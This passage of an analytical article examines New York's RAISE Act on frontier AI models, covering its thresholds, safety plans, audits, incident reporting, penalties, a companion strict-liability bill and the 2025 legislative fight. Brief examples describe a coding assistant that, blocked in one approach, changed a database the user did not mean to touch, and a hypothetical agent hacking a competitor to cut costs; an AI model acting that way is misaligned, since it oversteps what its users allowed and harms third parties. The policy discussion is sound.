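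Bores's own example of a covered company was one that made twenty distillations at $5 million each. Read strictly, the bill narrowly excludes that company, because it requires more than $5 million on one model and more than $100 million in total. Even a hundred distillations at exactly $5 million each would not qualify. Companies are unlikely to operate this way, and the bill's wording is also inconsistent. A later clause, which restates the test for companies planning a training run, refers only to having spent $5 million and $100 million, without "more than."

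The start-up in the fourth row shows why Bores kept saying that the $100 million threshold was a separate requirement. Its $6 million model is a frontier model, perhaps nearly as capable as its teacher, but the company has no duties until it has spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. Spending on training ordinary models does not count.

The bill does not cover the model in the last row because the model it learned from was not a frontier model. Bores gave DeepSeek's V3 as a real example. He assumed that V3 had learned from OpenAI's o1 and that o1 had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, and concluded that the bill would not cover V3. If both assumptions were right, the clause missed the model that had prompted it, though it could cover a successor that learned from a frontier model. The bill also does not cover a distillation of a distillation, however capable,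 because it covers only distillations of models that meet the test of operations and cost.

The bill defines compute cost as the average market price of renting the computing in the United States on the day training starts, whatever the company paid. A developer that owns its chips, or gets them cheaply from a parent company or a foreign government, can't use its low costs to stay under the threshold. But rental prices change. A chip that performs 10^15 operations a second needs about 28 million hours at full speed to reach 10^26. At $4 an hour that would cost about $111 million, enough to make the model a frontier model, but at $2 an hour it would cost about $56 million and the model would not be covered. If prices keep falling, developers can go further past 10^26 operations without being covered.

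Accredited universities are exempt to the extent that they are doing academic research. Bores reasoned that academics do not face the same commercial pressure to skip a safety test. The $100 million threshold already excluded almost every university, so the exemption changed little in practice, but it directly addressed academics' worries about SB 1047.

A company that is not yet a large developer, but plans a training run that would make it one, must write and publish a shorter safety plan before it starts training. If a developer sells all its rights in a model, the duties pass to the buyer. The introduced text has no clause about where a developer must operate, but Bores said the bill would apply to any model with some connection to New York, such as an app that people there can download or an employee who works there.

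### Critical harm

The bill's main duties concern critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion of damage to money or property, twice the dollar threshold in SB 1047. A large developer's model must have caused or materially enabled the harm in one of two ways.

One is the creation or use of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The other is an act by an AI model, with limited human intervention, that would be a crime requiring intent, recklessness or gross negligence if a person did it. Labenz called this "automated crime", and Bores said he would start using the phrase. Bores explained that the limit on human intervention was meant to protect developers from users who work hard to push a model into breaking some obscure law.

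When a person uses a model to do harm, the bill also does not attribute that person's actions to the developer unless the developer made the harm substantially easier or more likely. Bores gave the example of instructions for a nuclear weapon, where the developer is not responsible if a language model gives only the high-level overview that anyone could find with a search engine.

Bores said that the bill did not require developers to take account of cyber risk, because AI that can help hackers was already widely available and "maybe that ship has sailed". The text is less clear. It has a category for weapons but none for hacking, so a billion-dollar theft falls outside the definition if a criminal uses a model as an assistant, but within it if the model carries out the theft largely by itself. The person's share of the work becomes harder to establish as models take on longer tasks.

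### The safety plan and the ban on risky deployment

Before deploying a frontier model, a large developer must implement a written safety plan. The plan must describe protections that would reduce the risk of critical harm, security to prevent theft of the model, and the tests the developer will use to check whether the model is dangerous. It must also explain how those tests would reveal whether someone could modify the model, combine it with other software or use it to create another dangerous model. The plan must name senior staff responsible for compliance.

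The plan must also be specific enough for an outsider to check whether the developer has followed it. A promise to "test thoroughly for biological risk" would probably fail this requirement. A promise to have five virologists try to get dangerous laboratory instructions from every new model, and to delay release if any of them succeeds, would meet it, because an outsider could look for the virologists' reports and compare their dates with the release date.

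The developer must publish the plan and send a copy to the attorney general. The developer can black out trade secrets and details that would endanger public safety, but the attorney general can ask for the full version. The developer must also review the plan every year and keep records of its tests, in enough detail for someone else to repeat them, for as long as the model is deployed and five years after.

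This arrangement lets companies choose their own tests. Bores said the state was "largely letting the companies grade their own homework", while requiring the homework to be reasonable. He expected the right tests to change within months, too quickly for a statute to keep up.

Besides requiring large developers to write and follow a plan, the bill prohibits them from deploying a frontier model if that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Bores usually compared this to tobacco companies that knew their cigarettes caused cancer, explaining that a developer whose own tests showed a massive risk would have to stop. But the clause doesn't mention the developer's own tests, so a company whose tests found nothing could still violate it if the risk existed and a court found it unreasonable.

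To "deploy" a model includes simply using it, so the duties can begin before any customer sees it. Labenz had read the bill as leaving out a company's internal use. Bores corrected him, and thought more of the risk was now coming from inside the companies. The text exempts use that is reasonably necessary for developing the model itself or for testing that model or others, but not the use of one finished model to help build the next. An employee who asks the company's unreleased model to write code for its successor would probably be deploying it, though a company might argue that this is part of development. SB 1047 had also covered a developer's own use of its models, and Bores kept that rule while cutting much else.

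### Audits, incidents and employees

Every year a large developer has to hire an outside auditor to check whether it has met these duties. Bores told The Cognitive Revolution that he saw this as similar to SOC 2, a review that technology companies already know from their own suppliers. SOC stands for System and Organization Controls, and the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants sets the standard.

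In a SOC 2 review, a company that stores other people's data writes down how it protects that data. For example, it may state that it cancels a departing employee's access within a day. An independent accounting firm considers whether these measures are suitable for meeting the institute's security criteria. In the more thorough version, the firm also checks whether the company carried them out over several months. It might pick 25 people who left during that time and compare each person's departure date with the date the company closed their account. The firm's report gives its opinion and lists the exceptions it found, and customers read it before they trust the company with their data.

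Under the bill, the auditor would examine the safety plan and test records much as in a SOC 2 audit. The auditor would have to follow best practices and report any failure to comply, and the lead auditor would have to sign the report. The developer would publish the report with redactions. Bores liked the SOC 2 approach because it takes account of a company's size and risks instead of imposing one checklist on everyone. He also pointed out that all the companies the bill would cover already require SOC 2 reports from their own suppliers, so the idea was familiar to them.

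Bores's years of selling software to banks and government agencies may explain this choice better than his degree does. The comparison to SOC 2 has limits. SOC 2 reviewers are licensed accountants who use published criteria, whereas the bill required no license and named no standard for testing AI. The developer would choose and pay its own auditor. Bores acknowledged the danger that auditors would become too close to the companies, but did not want to legislate on it in advance.

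A developer must also report a safety incident to the attorney general within 72 hours. The text lists four kinds: a model acting on its own without a user's request, the theft or escape of a model's weights, the critical failure of a safety control, and unauthorized use of a model. An event counts only if it is demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm.

Without that condition, the first item alone would produce far too many reports, and people would stop reading them. Labenz mentioned a friend whose coding assistant, blocked in one approach, had found another and changed a database that the friend did not mean to touch. Strictly, the model had acted without a request, but Bores replied that the company would have nothing to report, because the mistake did not make a catastrophe more likely. He added that if an employee forgot to log out and a janitor might have seen some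 code, that would not be an incident under the bill, but China stealing the code would be. The final version of SB 1047 already had the same condition and almost the same list, so Bores's decision here was to keep them.

The bill protects employees who tell the attorney general or their own managers that the company's work poses an unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm. The company may not punish them or stop them from speaking, even if it has broken no other law. Contractors, unpaid advisers and company officers who work on these risks have the same protection. A worker can ask a court for an order against the company, which could include giving the worker their job back.

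The maximum penalty for retaliation is $10,000 per employee for each violation, paid to the employee. Bores called the protections "super weak" and said he would like a much higher figure. He said $10,000 was the usual amount across New York labor law, and that legislators had resisted raising it the year before, even for child labor violations, for fear that other increases would follow. He knew this system from the labor movement, where people are sometimes fired for organizing a union.

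### Penalties

Only the attorney general could sue over the safety duties. The maximum penalty was 5 percent of the total compute cost of the developer's frontier models for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. A lab with one $150 million model would face up to $7.5 million for a first violation and $22.5 million for a later one, while a company that had spent $1 billion would face up to $50 million and $150 million. SB 1047 had set higher rates, 10 and 30 percent, but applied them to the cost of a single model. The attorney general could also ask a court to order a developer to stop breaking the law, for example by withdrawing a model.

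Because the penalties were based on a large developer's spending on compute for its frontier models, the bill required the developer to report that figure to the attorney general each year. A company might be tempted to report a low number, but the bill prohibited knowingly false statements in these documents. The introduced text set no dollar maximum on penalties. In an interview that The Cognitive Revolution released on 20 May 2025, Labenz gave $30 million as the most a repeat offender could pay, and Bores agreed. Under the March percentages, that would be the limit only for a company that had spent exactly $200 million. The passed text set fixed limits of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

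The bill also bars a developer from using a contract to shift its responsibility to its customers. If a developer sets up subsidiaries to avoid paying, a court can hold the affiliated companies jointly liable.

### The strict-liability bill

Penalties under the RAISE Act would go to the state, except those for retaliation. Someone injured by a model would receive none of that money and would have to sue under existing law. Another of Bores's bills focused on people harmed by AI. He was already describing it in March 2025, but the official text, the New York State Assembly's *Understanding artificial intelligence act* (2025), is dated 9 June. Bores gave much of the credit for the idea to Victoria Gu, a Rhode Island state senator who had proposed a similar law.

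The bill makes the developer of a covered model strictly liable, however careful it was, for certain injuries to people who were not using the model. The injured person must show that the model caused the harm by doing something that would count as negligence, a crime or an intentional wrong if an adult of sound mind had done it. The developer is liable only if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended this conduct or could have anticipated it.

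Suppose a trucking company tells an AI agent to find ways to cut costs, and the agent breaks into a competitor's computers and deletes its orders. Under the bill, if the trucking company had no reason to expect this, the competitor could recover its losses from the agent's developer, however well the developer had tested it. If the trucking company had asked for the break-in, the developer would not be strictly liable. Similarly, an employer is often responsible for wrongs an employee commits at work, even when the employer did nothing wrong.

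Some wrongs depend on a state of mind, which a model might not have. Under the bill, a court considers what it would conclude about a person who did the same thing. If a person who deleted the orders would have intended the damage, the court presumes that the model did too, unless the developer persuades it otherwise. The developer cannot defend itself by arguing that AI systems have no minds.

The developer also escapes strict liability if the model met the standard of care that applies to people who do the same job. A model that reads medical scans would meet that standard if it missed a tumor that a competent radiologist would also have missed. Another defense applies if the model merely failed at its task in a way that would not be wrongful in a person. The victim still has to prove what the model did and that it caused the injury, so the text is more favorable to developers than Bores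 had suggested when he told City & State that under this bill "it is assumed you were at fault".

The bill would let a single injured person sue, with no minimum of 100 victims. It is otherwise narrower than the RAISE Act. It uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $100 million but leaves out distillation, so it would not apply to a model distilled cheaply from a frontier model.

Bores never disowned the liability bill, but he kept it separate from the RAISE Act, which needed votes from people who remembered the fight in California. The Carnegie Endowment attributes other states' shift from liability towards transparency partly to that fight. The liability bill was introduced three days before both houses passed the RAISE Act, too late to have much chance that year. It went to the Assembly's science and technology committee, where the New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A8833*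 (2025) still lists it. BillTrack50's *NY A08833* shows it in committee again on 7 January 2026, at the start of that year's session.

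## How Bores argued for the bill, 2025

When Bores explained the RAISE Act in 2025, he usually began by saying that it required little. He told The Cognitive Revolution in the spring that the bill was "laying out a floor", and that the few companies it covered had largely committed to its safety measures already. In December, after both houses had passed it, he told NPR in an interview that appears in KAXE's *President Trump moves to block state AI laws* (2025) that the law would keep existing promises in force so that companies "couldn't backslide".

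### The promises of 2023 and 2024

The best-known promises date from July 2023, when seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, agreed to the list in the Biden White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September. A second set followed in May 2024 at a summit in Seoul, and the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen companies that agreed to it. The table compares both sets with the RAISE Act as Bores introduced it.

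| Duty in the introduced text | White House, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for catastrophic risks | Yes, using the company's own staff and outsiders | Yes |
| Publish a safety plan | No, but publish reports on what each major new model can do and how it tested | Yes |
| Protect model weights from theft | Yes, for unreleased models | Yes, for unreleased models |
| Hold back a model that is too dangerous | No | Yes, above limits that the company sets |
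| Hire an outsider every year to check compliance | No | No, but explain how outsiders are involved, if at all |
| Report incidents to the government within 72 hours | No, only a general promise to share information | No, only a general promise to share information |
| Protect employees who report dangers | No | No |

The Seoul commitments are the closer match. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that the companies promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below agreed thresholds. Bores also told The Cognitive Revolution that a third-party audit "was part of the voluntary commitments", which overstates them. The White House list included outside testing of models, but an auditor under the RAISE Act would have checked whether the company had followed its plan.

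The legislature dropped the audit and the employee protections in June, so the passed text matched Bores's description better than the version he had defended in the spring. It still differed from his description in two ways, because it would have required companies to report incidents within 72 hours and allowed a court to overrule a company's judgment of how much risk was acceptable.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) tested whether companies already kept these promises, which would have weakened the case for a law, by scoring them on what they had publicly disclosed. On average they earned about half the available points. OpenAI earned more than 80 percent, but most companies got zero for protecting their model weights. A zero may mean only that a company didn't disclose its security measures, so the scores don't prove that anyone broke a promise.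 They do show that outsiders often couldn't tell, a problem that a duty to publish would address. The companies that made the commitments had also agreed to keep them until regulations on the same issues took effect, so they had expected some kind of law to follow.

### Competition between companies

Bores's main argument was that competition leads even well-meaning companies to cut safety testing. His late 2025 opinion piece, *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry’s race to the bottom*, gave an example with two companies. Company A spends six months on safety testing, while Company B spends three, launches first and takes customers from A. Company A tests its next model for only three months, and testing time then falls to two months and then one. Neither company wants a dangerous product, but each loses business if it alone is careful. A law that binds both can remove that disadvantage.

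Bores wrote that AI labs were already shortening their tests. The Financial Times had reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time it gave some testers from months to days. OpenAI replied that it had made its testing more efficient, partly through automation, which could make tests shorter without making them worse.

The bill would only partly have stopped the race in his example, because it set no minimum testing time. Both companies could write plans calling for one month of testing. But they would have to publish those plans, so customers and journalists could see the drop from six months, and the attorney general could argue in court that one month was unreasonable.

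Bores sometimes weakened this argument. When Labenz asked him in the spring about companies that publish their model weights, Bores said he did not think the bill would change behavior, because any board would already have a policy of not causing a hundred deaths. If that is right, the bill places little burden on companies but also achieves little. His two positions are compatible if he thought the law would matter only in rare cases, when a company is under pressure and its test results are ambiguous.

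Bores cited New York's data security rules as a precedent. The state imposed cybersecurity requirements on financial institutions in 2017, and its SHIELD Act of 2019 required any business that holds New Yorkers' data to protect it reasonably. Companies must report breaches, and the attorney general can sue. "Wall Street did not relocate to Delaware," he wrote. That is decent evidence that firms will tolerate such rules, but weaker evidence that the same method would work for catastrophes. Data breaches happen constantly, so companies and courts can learn from thousands of cases what reasonable protection looks like. No AI model has caused a critical harm as the bill defines it, so a court would have had no earlier cases to draw on.

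### Who decides what is reasonable

Bores acknowledged that the bill let companies judge their own safety work. He told Labenz that the outside audit and the word "reasonable" kept this from being a formality. After June, only the word "reasonable" remained. The version that the New York State Senate published used "reasonable" or "unreasonable" to set the standard for the safety plan, the safeguards and the ban on risky deployment.

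Lawyers have used the reasonable-person standard for nearly two centuries. A court asks what a careful person would have done in the defendant's position, knowing what the defendant knew or should have known. American law students learn a version from a 1947 case, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. Skipping the precaution is careless if

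B < P × L.

Suppose another month of testing would cost a developer $5 million, including the delay, and would remove some chance of a billion-dollar disaster. If that chance is one in a hundred, the expected loss is $10 million and skipping the testing is careless. If it is one in a thousand, the expected loss is $1 million and the company can reasonably go ahead. Insurers can estimate the probability of a car accident from past records, but nobody has such records for AI catastrophes, and honest experts' estimates could differ by far more than a factor of ten.

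Labenz made a similar calculation in the podcast. If a pandemic like COVID killed ten million people, a one-in-100,000 chance of causing one would amount to a hundred expected deaths, the same number as the bill's threshold. He doubted that any developer could rule out a risk that small. Bores had just pointed out that the bill covered only weapons and crimes, not ordinary accidents, but that does not help a company estimate the odds. He called the reasonable-person standard a "totally unsatisfying answer", but thought that a fast-moving field needed rules that could adapt.

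He also said that about as many commenters wanted more detail as wanted less government, and took this as a sign that he had the balance about right. This is weak evidence, since a vague rule could draw both complaints.

Some critics worried mainly about who would benefit from the bill's vagueness. *New York’s RAISE Act expands executive power over AI*, published by the libertarian think tank Reason Foundation, objected that the bill gave the attorney general extraordinary discretion to determine what an unreasonable risk was. The attorney general could only sue, and a judge would decide whether a risk was unreasonable. But a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit will pay attention to the attorney general's reading of the law, especially when there are no court decisions to consult.

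Labenz suggested a compromise in which the state would require the plan but do less to judge the result. Bores refused, saying that without some standard, a company could submit one sentence about building AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people across most tasks). The enacted text was closer to Labenz's proposal. According to Phillips-Robins and Singer, it lets companies choose their own methods but requires them to follow those methods, and it drops the ban on deploying unreasonably risky models.

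### Tobacco, oil and uranium

To defend that ban, Bores gave Labenz the examples of the tobacco companies and of the oil companies, which had known about climate change for decades and denied it. In December he was still telling NPR that the bill would stop companies from releasing models that "fail their own tests". But neither the introduced text nor the passed one tied the ban to a company's tests. His description was easier to defend, because it sounded as if companies would only have to meet their own standards. A ban written that way would also have rewarded companies for not testing their models, since they could not fail tests they did not run.

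Labenz had a different worry about the tobacco comparison. He said smokers know the risk and choose to take it, and that the bill had nothing to do with people's private habits. Bores agreed, and said he used AI every day and was not comparing it to smoking. He said he was only pointing to companies that knew of a danger and went ahead anyway.

The tobacco case supports a duty to disclose, because company scientists privately linked smoking to cancer in the 1950s while the companies told the public that nobody had proved it. But Bores was wrong to tell NPR that the companies were "the first to know". Independent researchers in Britain and the United States published strong evidence in 1950 by comparing the smoking habits of patients with and without lung cancer. They could do this because thousands of people were already ill. Outsiders cannot study an unreleased AI model in that way, so its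 developer may be the only one who knows what it can do, which makes the case for disclosure stronger for AI than for cigarettes.

The case for stopping a release is weaker, because testing an AI model shows what it might help someone do, not how many people it has harmed. Oil is a better comparison here than tobacco. Exxon's scientists forecast global warming around 1980, before most of it had happened, and later temperatures closely matched their forecasts, so a company's forecast can be good enough to act on. But those scientists had well-understood physics and a long temperature record, and nobody has anything similar for estimating the chance that a chatbot's user builds a weapon. Governments also never banned cigarettes or gasoline because of what the companies knew, so both examples show why secrecy is harmful but not that banning a release is the right remedy.

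The comparison with uranium that Bores made to City & State in March supports a more modest claim, that basic safety rules can make a dangerous technology usable. Nuclear regulators can measure how far uranium has been enriched. Most power stations use fuel with 3 to 5 percent of the isotope that splits easily, while a bomb needs about 90 percent. No one has a comparable measurement for the danger of an AI model. Uranium is also scarce and hard to process, whereas anyone who has a model's weights can copy them.

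The uranium comparison can also be used against the bill. In *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*, Will Rinehart (2025) of the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, praised the bill's goal but argued that it was wrong to treat models as the key point of control, and that the real risk was how easily people could get dangerous materials. On this view, the state should restrict access to uranium, not to instructions for building a bomb. This approach works well for nuclear weapons but less well for biological ones, because a small sample of a virus can reproduce and many of the tools have ordinary uses. Controls on materials also wouldn't stop a model from committing crimes over the internet.

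### Evidence for a harm that has not happened

Since Bores could not point to victims, he relied on laboratory tests and on warnings from people in the industry. *The time for smart, responsible AI regulation is now*, which he and Gounardes published in City & State in May 2025, cited OpenAI's finding that its latest model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat and was "on the cusp" of helping novices. It also cited the International AI Safety Report, a review by scientists from many countries. In one test described there, evaluators preferred a model's plans for biological weapons to those of experts with PhDs 72 percent of the time. The evaluators judged only written plans, so the result does not show that anyone could build a weapon from them. But some of the plans contained details that the evaluators could not find online, which matters because the bill excluded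 help that anyone could get from a search engine.

His other examples were weaker. In the race-to-the-bottom piece he wrote that MIT students without science backgrounds had used chatbots to identify viruses capable of causing a pandemic, and ways to get them, in under an hour. The exercise had no comparison group using only a search engine, so it could not show what the chatbots had added. He also described criminals discussing on the dark web how to misuse Hexstrike-AI, a tool made for testing computer defenses, within hours of its release. He often cited cyberattacks of this kind, but the bill as passed counted a crime only if the model acted with "no meaningful human intervention", which left out most such misuse.

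Gounardes and Bores (2025) also relied on industry warnings in *Sam Altman is Right*, their statement of 31 July. Altman, who runs OpenAI, had said that AI's ability to create biological threats was becoming "quite significant" and that the world was not taking the company's warnings seriously. The two legislators agreed and wrote that "the time to regulate AI to prevent catastrophe is now". Altman had not asked for a state law in the remarks they quoted, and in May he had told a Senate committee that he found it hard to imagine complying with fifty different sets of rules. Gounardes and Bores could reasonably accept his estimate of the danger and reject his view of the remedy, but their wording made him sound like a supporter of the bill.

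The July statement also fits badly with the tobacco comparison, because cigarette makers denied the danger of their products while AI companies were announcing the danger of theirs. Critics could say the companies exaggerate the danger to make their products sound powerful. Bores could answer that a company that warns of a danger and keeps selling the product should still be regulated.

On 21 August, Gounardes and Bores (2025) wrote in *Europe's New AI Rules Make Clear—the RAISE Act is Feasible and Necessary* that Amazon, Microsoft, OpenAI and dozens of others had voluntarily agreed to the European Union's new Code of Practice. They said this exposed as "a lie" the claim that companies could not follow such rules.

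The code explains how developers can comply with the EU's AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models had begun to apply on 2 August. Signing was only partly voluntary, because a company that declined, as Meta did, would still have to obey the act and show its compliance in some other way. The code's chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all developers of such models, while its chapter on safety and security applies only to the few whose models pose systemic risk. The act presumes systemic risk when a model is trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of New York's threshold. Most of the roughly two dozen signatories had no such model, so their signatures have little bearing on the RAISE Act.

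The comparison holds up well for the largest companies. Under the safety chapter they must write a safety framework, assess risks that include biological weapons and loss of control, decide before release whether the remaining risk is acceptable, normally bring in outside evaluators, and report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office. Some of this went further than the RAISE Act as passed, which no longer required outside evaluators. The bill was stricter on timing, allowing 72 hours to report the theft of a model's weights where the code allows five days. It also required companies to publish the plan itself, with redactions, while under the code the framework goes to the AI Office and the public gets only a summary where one is needed. Signing the code in August did not show that a company had complied with it, but it made it hard for OpenAI or Amazon to call a written safety plan impossible.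 Gounardes and Bores (2025) used the same argument again on 29 September in *California Shows Commonsense AI Safeguards are Possible*, which welcomed the signing of SB 53.

### An advocate who likes the product

Bores could quote AI companies comfortably because he did not present himself as their opponent. He told Labenz that "these labs are not the enemy" and that he looked forward to medical discoveries and better cyber defense. He had once spent four hours on hold with a government agency, and thought a chatbot could have answered his question and freed the line for someone who needed a person. He approved of a New York law that stops agencies from replacing public employees with AI, because he thought workers who felt safe in their jobs would be more willing to learn AI tools.

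By Bores's classification, most state AI bills dealt with present harms, which the RAISE Act did not address. This made it easier for him to talk to companies, since he was not criticizing what they were selling that year. But he also had to persuade people to care about a danger they had not experienced, when many of his constituents were more worried about work.

He shared that worry. People used to be able to retrain after losing a job to a machine, he said, because the next big change would not come until after they had retired. If AI learns new skills every few months, workers may finish retraining and find the new job gone too. He said nobody had a policy answer to this. In November 2025 he and Wayne Spence, president of a large union of state employees, published *RAISE Act will protect New Yorkers from unchecked AI* (Bores and Spence, 2025), an opinion piece in the Buffalo News. They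 called the benefits of AI clear, including its help with government employees' tasks, but argued that it also created risks "that no one should have to shoulder". The RAISE Act contained nothing about jobs.

### Fifty states and one Congress

Opponents often said that even a good AI rule should not come from New York State. TechRepublic's *RAISE Act* quoted a warning from Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by AI investors and companies, that a "patchwork" of uninformed state laws would slow American progress and help China win the race for AI. Bores replied that the group did not want "any regulation whatsoever", which questioned its motives but did not address its objection to state laws.

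Bores told Tech Brew in November that the patchwork of state laws was a real problem and that fifty different sets of rules forever would be bad. He would count it as a failure if the RAISE Act were still the only standard in five or ten years. But he expected no federal law soon, and thought that states should experiment until Congress could copy what worked. At a conference in early June, he said that New York had enacted 774 laws in 2023 and Congress 27. The comparison overstates how much more the states do, since most of New York's laws are minor and pass almost unanimously, as Bores himself had told Labenz. His other reasons for acting at the state level were that a state can pass a bill in weeks, unusual coalitions can form there, and legislators often answer their own phones.

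In the same talk he went through eight bills on advanced AI from that year. The Colorado and California bills focused on protecting employees who report dangers, and California's also proposed a public computing cluster. Illinois proposed making companies disclose their safety plans, Vermont proposed risk management plans and regular incident reports, and Rhode Island proposed strict liability. Massachusetts had almost copied SB 1047, and Texas had removed frontier models from its bill. Together with New York's, these bills were close to the patchwork the industry feared. But four of the eight had already failed or were about to, and Bores had told Labenz that there could be no conflict until one state had passed a bill.

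He also said that legislators in "maybe 6 or so states" who were working on frontier model legislation were "all on a group text". Bores did not name the other members, and his is the only account of what the group did. He told Labenz that he liked the idea of a formal agreement between states, and that the legislators had shown they were happy to copy each other once one succeeded.

In May 2025 House Republicans proposed to bar states from regulating AI for ten years, which could have blocked the RAISE Act. Gounardes and Bores (2025) replied on 12 May, in *Federal Proposal to Block State AI Regulation is Deeply Irresponsible*, that nobody could declare a changing technology safe and leave it unmonitored for a decade. "This is not innovation; it's abdication," they wrote. The House passed the moratorium as part of President Trump's large budget bill. According to the National Law Review,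 senators then softened it to let states regulate if they were willing to risk losing federal money. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, and Morgan Lewis' *New York Seeks to RAISE the Bar on AI Regulation* (2025) noted that the enacted law did not contain it.

Bores could argue against the moratorium more easily than against the patchwork complaint, because the moratorium would have blocked state rules without replacing them with a federal one. A second attempt in Congress failed later in the year. On 11 December Trump signed an executive order that directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws it considered onerous. Bores told NPR that Congress should not say "we can't get our act together to pass one law" and then stop everyone else. He added that nobody had sued over these laws before, so nobody could have thought them onerous. That argument was weak, at least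 for frontier models, because Hochul had not yet signed the RAISE Act and SB 53 was not due to take effect until January.

By then California had passed a law, so Bores could no longer argue that no state had gone first. In the spring he had said that once one state had a law, the others should discuss how to match it. In December he gave NPR a reason for the two states to differ, saying that California had a "transparency standard" and New York had "the only pending real safety standard". The agreement with Hochul that month settled the question in favor of matching. Phillips-Robins and Singer concluded in February 2026 that the feared patchwork had not appeared for frontier models, and noted that legislators in Michigan and Utah had introduced similar bills. Illinois went further than New York and California in 2026 with a law that requires outside safety auditors, according to the California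 State Senate.

A later bipartisan bill in Congress came closer to the exchange Bores said he wanted. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* describes a draft that would stop states for three years from regulating AI model development and would include federal measures against catastrophic risks.

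## Building support in Albany and the votes of June 2025

Gounardes had more experience than Bores in passing bills that large technology companies opposed. He is a lawyer from Bay Ridge, Brooklyn, who won his seat in 2018 by defeating a long-serving Republican. He sponsored the Senate versions of two laws that Hochul signed in June 2024 after heavy lobbying by the technology industry. One requires a parent's consent before a social media company can show a child a feed chosen by an algorithm. The other limits the data companies can collect about people under 18.

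The two sponsors divided the work roughly by house and by skill. Bores wrote the first draft, exchanged versions with the AI laboratories and later answered detailed questions in the Assembly. Gounardes carried the bill in the Senate and explained it to people unfamiliar with frontier models. On the day it passed, Gounardes (2025), in *Sen. Gounardes’ AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, asked, "Would you let your child ride in a car with no seatbelt or airbags?" The comparison suited a senator known for protecting children online, but it fit the bill loosely, because seat belts protect passengers in ordinary accidents and the RAISE Act dealt only with catastrophes. It would not have changed what a chatbot could say to a child.

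### The coalition

*'Give the American people a say in how AI develops'* (Gioino, 2026), a Fortune article based on an interview with Bores, put the coalition behind the RAISE Act at 55 organizations, with interests ranging from AI policy to chatbots in schools. Neither sponsor appears to have published a list, so outsiders cannot check the number, but some supporters are known.

AI safety groups cared most about the bill itself. Nathan Calvin, a vice president of Encode, worked on both this bill and SB 1047, according to TechCrunch's *New York passes a bill to prevent AI-fueled disasters*. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped lay the foundations of modern neural networks, also backed the RAISE Act. They wanted companies to have legal duties before a disaster happened.

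Other groups came to the RAISE Act through a larger package of AI bills. On 20 May, Kristen Gonzalez, who chairs the Senate's technology committee, held a press conference for the package, and Bores and Gounardes spoke for their bill. Gonzalez (2025), in *Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Legislators Announce Transformative AI Legislative Package*, quoted five advocates, none of whom mentioned the RAISE Act or catastrophic risk. Mario Cilento, president of the state AFL-CIO, the main federation of New York's unions, endorsed Gonzalez's own bill on automated decisions by government agencies. Christopher Ford of the Public Employees Federation, whose president later wrote an opinion piece with Bores, wanted people to keep making those decisions and the state to train its workforce. The Electronic Privacy Information Center worried about discrimination. Common Sense Media, which campaigns on children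 and technology, wanted safeguards for families, and the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project wanted Congress to leave the states alone.

It is therefore hard to tell how many of the 55 worked for the RAISE Act in particular and how many supported a package that included it. In December 2025, however, more than 150 parents signed a letter urging Hochul to sign the bill itself without changes.

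The proposed federal ban on state AI laws helped keep these groups together because it threatened all their bills. On 15 May, Gonzalez, Gounardes and more than fifty other New York legislators wrote to the Speaker of the U.S. House, asking him to remove the ban. An industry coalition also wrote to legislators, saying that the RAISE Act would "impose unworkable burdens on technology developers", according to Pluribus News' *N.Y. lawmakers make final push for AI regulations*.

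Support in the Assembly also grew. At the end of March 2025, Bores had 17 co-sponsors, all Democrats, according to the New York State Assembly. The first listed was Micah Lasher of Manhattan, who later that year became one of Bores's rivals for Congress. Open States now lists 48 sponsors including Bores, nearly a third of the house. FastDemocracy's *Relates to the training and use of artificial intelligence frontier models* (2025) shows that two of the later sponsors, Keith Brown and Michael Tannousis, are Republicans.

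### Committees and printings

The Assembly's science and technology committee had the bill for twelve weeks. Its chair, Steven Otis, a Westchester Democrat, supported the bill. On 29 May the committee sent it to the Codes Committee, which reviews bills that create penalties. While it was there, Bores replaced the A printing with the B printing on 9 June. The bill moved on 11 June to Ways and Means, which considers effects on the state's finances, and the next day to the Rules Committee. The Speaker controls Rules, and late in the session it decides which bills reach the floor.

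The bill took a shorter route through the Senate. Gounardes amended it twice, on 3 and 9 June, but the Senate's technology committee never voted on it. Open States records that the Senate moved the bill from that committee to the Rules Committee on 12 June. The Rules Committee met while the full Senate was in session and reported the bill with dozens of others, and the Senate accepted the whole list by voice vote.

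This timetable was normal for Albany. Lasher writes in *A View from the Assembly Chamber* that the Assembly passes hundreds of bills in the last five or six days of the session, and that its leaders often leave their hardest choices until then. He had cut his own priorities to seven or eight bills that seemed to have a chance. A sponsor with dozens of bills has to persuade the committee chairs and the Speaker's staff to take one of them up, mostly in private.

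Opponents complained that the legislature had rushed the RAISE Act and held no public hearing. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the bill posted on the forum LessWrong, called this nonsense, because the bill had been public for months, the Assembly debated it, and New York bills do not usually get hearings. That is a fair answer about the bill as a whole, but the text that passed was only three days old, the minimum the rules normally allowed, and differed a good deal from the version people had been discussing since March.

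### What changed between March and June

The A printing, as published by the New York State Senate, kept the main duties and the original test for a large developer. The largest cuts came in the B printing.

| Provision | Introduced text, March | Passed text, June |
|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Protection for employees who report dangers | Yes, with a penalty of up to $10,000 for retaliation | None |
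| Maximum penalty | 5 percent of spending on compute for frontier models, then 15 percent | $10 million, then $30 million |
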